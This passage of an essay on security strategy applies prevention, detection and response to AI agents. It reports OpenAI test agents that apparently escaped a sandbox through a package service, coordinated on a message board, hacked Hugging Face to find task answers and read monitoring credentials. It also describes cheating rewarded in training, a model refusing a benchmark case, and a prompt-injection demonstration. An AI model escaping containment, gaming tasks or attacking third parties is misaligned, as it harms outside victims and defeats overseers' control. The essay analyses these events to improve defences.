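- **Act.** The team makes the changes, which can require access to any part of the network.

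In Schwartau's terms, the middle two steps can take up most of R, the reaction time. A technician may need only a minute to disconnect a server, but hours to find out whether the company can do without it and who has the authority to decide.

Schneier concluded that "you can't automate IR" (incident response) because networks, attacks, organisations and regulations all differ, and response requires thinking. He wanted technology that helps people without replacing them. Co3's product fitted this description. It drew up a response plan and launched it automatically, but the work it automated was assigning tasks and keeping records. As a general rule, Schneier's claim was already too strong in 2014, since the Slammer worm had shown that some attacks are over before anyone has time to think about a response.

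AI agents now allow a better test. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 AI models copies of the disks of ten computers that the researchers had broken into themselves. They staged the attacks so that 30–40% of the attackers' actions set off alerts and the rest left only traces that triggered no alert. Each model had to investigate, report what had happened and write a repair plan. Three AI judges scored the work against 280 checkpoints, and on a sample, their scores closely matched a human expert's.

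Every model was better at finding problems than at planning repairs, and none fully resolved any of the ten cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, scoring 79% for detection and 66% for planning, although it produced nothing for one case because it refused on safety grounds. GPT-5.5 scored 71% and 36%. The plans usually began correctly, by killing a malicious program or deleting a file, but left out later steps such as changing stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's connection to the outside or checking that the business's own services still worked. The models also tended to follow the alerts instead of searching the whole disk, so they often missed the hidden mechanisms that let an intruder return after a clean-up. Even so, they averaged 59% on these mechanisms, compared with 2% for a conventional scanner.

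Wang and colleagues then gave some of the models written procedures from a professional response team, with no information about the cases themselves. On a computer that attackers had hijacked to mine cryptocurrency, GPT-5.4's planning score rose from 26% to 83%. This counts against Schneier's reason for thinking that response can't be automated, because much of a good response is evidently routine enough to write down, even though attacks differ. His point still has some force, because on one of the more complex cases the procedures lowered another model's detection score by 12 points, probably because the model stopped looking after it finished the list.

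The models only wrote plans from a frozen disk. They did not have to act while an intruder was still active or get an executive to approve a shutdown, so the test covers observing and part of orienting much better than deciding and acting. Wang and colleagues also compared the models with a scanner, not with human responders, who might also have missed things. AI companies have released stronger models since. The results are a reason not to leave clean-up to these 23 models unsupervised, but they do not show that response will always need people.

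### Learning from attacks

Detection can also show a defender where to put protection. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009), Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues proved that a defender who learns from attacks can do almost as well as one who plans ahead with full knowledge of the system.

In their model, a network is a set of steps an attacker can take, such as getting from a web server to a database. The defender has a fixed budget, and spending more of it on a step makes that step cost the attacker more. In each round the defender divides the budget among the steps, the attacker sees the division and chooses a route, and the defender then learns the route. The learning defender starts with no knowledge of the network and, after each attack, moves some money from the other steps to the ones the attacker used.

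Barth and colleagues compared the attacker's average profit against this defender with the profit against the best fixed defence. The difference is at most

B × √(ln n / 2T) + B × (ln n + c) / T

where B is the budget, n is the number of possible steps, T is the number of attacks so far, and c depends on how hard the steps are to defend. The difference shrinks towards zero as attacks go on, but slowly. With 100 steps and c = 1, it is at most 21% of the budget after 100 attacks and 5% after 1,000.

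The learning defender can also do better than a planner who misjudges what the attacker wants. Suppose a firm has ten equally exposed databases and only one is worth stealing. A planner who doesn't know which one is valuable will spread the budget evenly, and the attacker's return will be ten times what it would be if the whole budget protected the right database. The learning defender finds out from the attacks which database the attacker wants.

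This is good support for Schneier's view that defenders should watch what attackers do, but not for spending on detection at the expense of prevention. The learning defender spends its whole budget on making attacks harder and gets information about them for free. The model also assumes that the defender sees every attack. A defender who noticed 4% of them, as the Defense Department's organisations did, would learn far more slowly and might learn the wrong lesson, because the easiest attacks to notice may not be the ones that matter.

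The proof also assumes that the defender can move money around without penalty, which is easier with staff time than with equipment the firm has already bought. It assumes that more spending always raises the attacker's cost in proportion, so a single patch never closes a route completely. Finally, it defines success as reducing the attacker's return, which may differ from the defender's loss, since a vandal can ruin a company without gaining anything.

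Above all, the defender must survive every attack. Barth and colleagues had in mind losses such as stolen credit card numbers, which are regrettable but don't end the business. They wrote that their approach is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no "next round" in which to use what it has learned.

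## How the principle is applied to AI systems

Schneier argues that protection also fails for AI agents, which are AI models that take actions with software tools over many steps. Their best-known weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. A conventional program keeps its instructions apart from its data, but a language model reads both as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from an attacker's. In August 2025, Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quoted Schneier's assessment that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

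*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) advises defenders to assume that malicious instructions will get in and to stop them later. In one demonstration, researchers put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the victim asked an AI assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and secretly streamed video of the victim. A defender who can't block the invitation can still prevent the assistant from starting video calls. Most of the essay's advice is similar, such as limiting what an agent may do and keeping malicious instructions out of its long-term memory. This approach is closer to defence in depth than to detection and response, because the later barriers are mostly preventive too.

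Recovery is also hard. In a 2025 essay excerpted on Simon Willison's Weblog, Schneier and Barath Raghavan pointed out that an agent's memory can retain malicious instructions. The owner can remove them by wiping the memory, but this also erases the context of the job.

Others have arrived at the same structure of prevention, detection and response while working on their own problems. In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, Siddik (2026) reviewed research on agents that can hack and concluded that the environment in which a company tests such an agent is part of the security boundary. Siddik advises companies to check every route out of that environment before a test, keep records during it, and decide beforehand who can pause it and who must notify outsiders. OpenAI adopted a similar structure after its test agents broke into another company.

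### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents ran in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from the internet, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the tasks. An independent investigation by the research institute METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and some 1,200 exchanged messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

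The trouble had begun two months earlier. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents turned an internal service for software packages into a message board, then reached the internet. | Around 26 May an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
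| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the package service. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the service. | Responders discovered the break-in, revoked credentials and rebuilt the service. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. | OpenAI did not notice. |
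| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed the attacker. |
| 16–17 July | Agents were by now attacking OpenAI's own research network. | Hugging Face disclosed the breach without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| 19 July | Agents took control of an OpenAI research cluster. | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. |
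| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, told Hugging Face, and announced it publicly the next day. |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort real signals from the daily noise, a job that false alarms make hard for people. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

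Even so, the intruders had been inside for "roughly two and a half days", according to Hugging Face's later account, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. Most of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that responders were slow to see one during the intrusion.

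The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said, according to the security company Elastic, that the only customer content the agents accessed was test solutions in five datasets. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories, which no response can undo.

### What failed at OpenAI

The sandbox failed first. It had no direct internet connection, but agents could reach the package service, which could reach the internet. Many tests also shared credentials for that service. In early July OpenAI blocked the flaw it had found and withdrew those credentials, but it left the agents connected to the rebuilt service, and they got out of the sandbox again about a day after the tests resumed.

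Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety specialist who used to audit systems for nuclear plants, said in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) that the environment was never truly sealed because it was connected to a package service. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), also thought OpenAI should have found a way to do this, although he did not know the details of its setup. After the breach, OpenAI removed the package service from the environment. This makes research that needs outside software harder, but the incident is weak evidence that prevention was bound to fail, because OpenAI had a stronger barrier available and had not used it.

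OpenAI could also have given the agents less reason to attack, since an AI company trains its own agents and sets their tasks, whereas a bank can't control what burglars want. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the research model for cheating and for probing its surroundings. It is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

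Detection was patchy. OpenAI had software that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but had not run it on these tests. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the safeguards that block hacking, since they would have spoiled the measurement, but monitoring would have left the results intact.

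The response was worse, because people at OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the agents reached Hugging Face. In May the information did not reach the leaders who later needed it. In June staff let the test go on. In July responders discovered the break-in and blocked the flaw behind it, but OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days later. OpenAI could have stopped easily because it could switch off the agents itself, while the defenders Schneier describes have to wait for the police.

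These decisions were harder than they look in hindsight. An alert about hacking is not very surprising during a test of hacking, and the staff on call may have taken it as a sign that the test was working. But OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

The response was slow even on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents were reading 956 stored secrets, and by 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. At 17:34 an agent solved the task OpenAI had set it. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

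### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

OpenAI combines blocking, detection and correction to safeguard its public products. It uses classifiers, programs that sort requests and answers into safe and unsafe, to block dangerous hacking. It also gives the model standing instructions to stay within set limits. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model can review risky actions and either block them or refer them to the user.

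After the incident, OpenAI tested how these safeguards would have handled it. The classifiers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, and the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Using the standard instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

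These results are encouraging, but OpenAI was evaluating its own monitors. It had studied the incident to make them better at finding this kind of behaviour, which probably makes the results look better than they should, and its announcement gives no false alarm rate. The monitors also depend on agents writing down their plans, which these agents did very openly but others may not. Paging the security team only helps if someone then stops the test, which on-call staff had considered unnecessary in June.

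Under one of OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default in June, when the test went on unless someone found a reason to stop it. OpenAI also aims to send the notification within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging the activity, so the two steps should take about an hour. With more than a day's warning, this easily meets Schwartau's condition that protection must last longer than detection and response take.

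On 11 July, agents first obtained credentials from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and had posted them on the message board within 26 minutes. A response that took an hour would therefore have been too slow if the first alarm had come from inside Hugging Face. The alarm has to go off while agents are still trying to leave the sandbox. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns in severe cases to need no human decision. A false alarm would then interrupt a test, which is much easier to accept than interrupting a bank's payments.

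OpenAI's other changes cover protection, detection and response. It is putting risky code in more isolated sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls, adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and building tools to stop any type of test across the company. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation.

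### Why the layers must be independent

OpenAI's main security lesson was that a company needs several overlapping controls across prevention, detection and mitigation, and that these must be independent of one another. Arithmetic shows why. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If all three miss the same attacks, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing.

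Even a small overlap does most of the harm. Suppose 1% of attacks exploit a blind spot common to all three layers, while each layer still misses 10% overall. Each then misses about 9.1% of the remaining attacks, and the share that gets past all three is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107

This is about 1.07%, more than ten times the figure for independent layers. A fourth layer with the same blind spot could not bring it below 1%, so finding the blind spot would help more than adding the layer.

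Prevention is harder with large numbers of agents. If 700 agents each made one independent attempt against layers that let through only 0.1% of attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. Real agents make many attempts and can learn from one another. OpenAI's agents posted on the message board their methods for reaching the internet, so other agents could use them.

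OpenAI's defences overlapped in this way. The package service supplied software, but it also gave agents a place to communicate and a way out of the sandbox, so one weak component undermined both the sandbox and the separation between agents. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. An intruder with those credentials may be able to interfere with detection as well as prevention.

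The 10% in these calculations is invented, and nobody has good figures to replace it. Siddik found that research usually studies one control at one point in a system, which leaves unclear how the controls work together when an agent is running. So how much each measure helps in practice is largely unknown. OpenAI made a start by testing safeguards after the breach, but it tested them on an attack whose details it already knew.

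### When protection gets in the way of response

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This meant submitting real attack commands, and the models' safety guardrails blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The model providers' protection had obstructed Hugging Face's response, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

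Schneier argued in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Policy*, that all attempts to control AI are futile, including restricted access, export controls, kill switches and pauses in research. Most apply in only one country, most do nothing about models that people run on their own machines, and foreign developers are at most a few months behind. He concluded that the United States should let defenders have the best models.

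His case for giving defenders access is strong, but "futile" goes too far, much as his advice against more prevention did in 2000. A few months' delay gives defenders time to patch, just as a safe protects a bank by slowing thieves down. His reasons concern outsiders who misuse a model, so they don't count against a company sealing its own test environment. Three months earlier, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), he and Raghavan had themselves recommended putting devices that nobody can patch behind strict firewalls and giving each part of a system only the access it needs. Hugging Face drew a milder lesson from its own experience. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers, but added that this was no argument against safety measures on commercial models.

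### Harm that nobody can undo

Hugging Face could recover by replacing its credentials and rebuilding its machines. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered dangers that would not allow recovery because they could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People have learned to handle most dangers by trial and error: something goes wrong, they limit the damage, and they do better next time. Bostrom argued that this cannot work for existential risks because nobody would be left to learn, or the loss would be permanent. In his view, societies must foresee such disasters and pay for prevention before they have experienced one.

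Schneier's risk management relies on surviving losses and learning from them, as credit card companies do with fraud. Existential risks offer no record of past losses to learn from. By Bostrom's argument, society must therefore rely mainly on prevention and act on weaker evidence than it would demand for ordinary risks.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg gave more room to the later defences in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They distinguished prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting, response, which stops it from becoming global, and resilience, which lets some people survive a global catastrophe. Humanity dies out only if all three fail:

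P(extinction) = P(prevention fails) × P(response fails) × P(resilience fails)

The second and third probabilities are conditional on the earlier defences having failed, so the formula holds even when the defences share a blind spot. A shared blind spot makes those two probabilities higher.

Suppose the three layers have a 10%, 20% and 5% chance of failing. The risk of extinction is then 0.1%, and halving any one of those chances halves the risk. Money should therefore go wherever it buys the largest proportional reduction in a layer's chance of failure. The first improvements to a neglected layer are often the cheapest, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concluded that it is usually best to invest substantially in all three.

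By the same formula, improving prevention reduces risk most when the later layers are weak. Suppose prevention fails 10% of the time against some threat, while response and resilience would each fail 90% of the time. The risk is 8.1%. Lowering prevention's failure rate by five percentage points cuts the risk to 4.05%, but lowering response's by the same amount cuts it only to 7.65%. An AI system that could outpace its human responders and disable their tools might be a threat of this kind. However, nobody can measure these probabilities, and a planner who wrongly assumes that response is hopeless will neglect a layer that might have worked.

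Bostrom disagrees with Cotton-Barratt and colleagues less than he seems to. He ruled out learning from an existential catastrophe after it has happened, while they use "response" to mean stopping a catastrophe that is still growing. People can also learn from smaller failures that resemble the large one. OpenAI called one such failure, the Hugging Face breach, a "warning shot", but the tests had continued after an earlier warning, the agents' internet access in May.
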